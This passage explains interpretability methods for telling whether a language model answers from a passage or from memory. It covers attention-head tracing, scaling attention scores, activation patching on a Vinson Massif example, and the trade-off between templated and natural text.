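The head also attended strongly to the answer's position in the passage when the model answered from memory. Using the head to trace an answer can therefore wrongly identify a sentence as the source when the answer came from the model's weights. Attention to "Oslo" shows that the model has located the word, but not that it will use it in its answer. When the researchers multiplied the scores that determine attention to this position by ten in three layers, the models switched from memory to the passage in 92 per cent of cases.

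### Clear contrasts and natural text

Basu and colleagues argue that templates don't suit real question answering, where passages vary in length and content. Other results support this. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), assertive wording made models follow a passage more often in controlled experiments, but had almost no correlation with how they used real documents. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found using questions about the first entity in a prompt reproduced 93 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour on such questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth entity. This drop would not show up in tests with a short template that always asks about the first entity.

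Natural text has shortcuts too, and they are harder to see. The product names that revealed their makers came from an established collection of facts, and researchers noticed this only in a replication. In a templated dataset, the researcher can list every feature that predicts the answer and balance it. It is therefore better to use templates to find a layer and natural text to try to refute the finding.

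Some of the control can carry over to natural passages. One of the generated articles in the study of extractive answers describes Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica first climbed in 1966. Suppose the source version places it in Africa and asks where it is, and the target version places it in Asia and asks when it was first climbed. Patching the final position from source to target doesn't require the other tokens to match, so it works on texts of any length. An answer of "Asia" would show that the request or its position transferred, "Africa" that the answer word transferred, "Antarctica" that the request transferred but the model answered from memory, and "1966" that the patch had no effect.

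Moving the sentence about the location in one version would distinguish the request from the position. But the article places the mountain on only one continent, so a state that carried only "name a continent" would also produce "Asia". Few real articles link one person to four cities through four different relations, so researchers still need to write their own passages to test for the relation itself.
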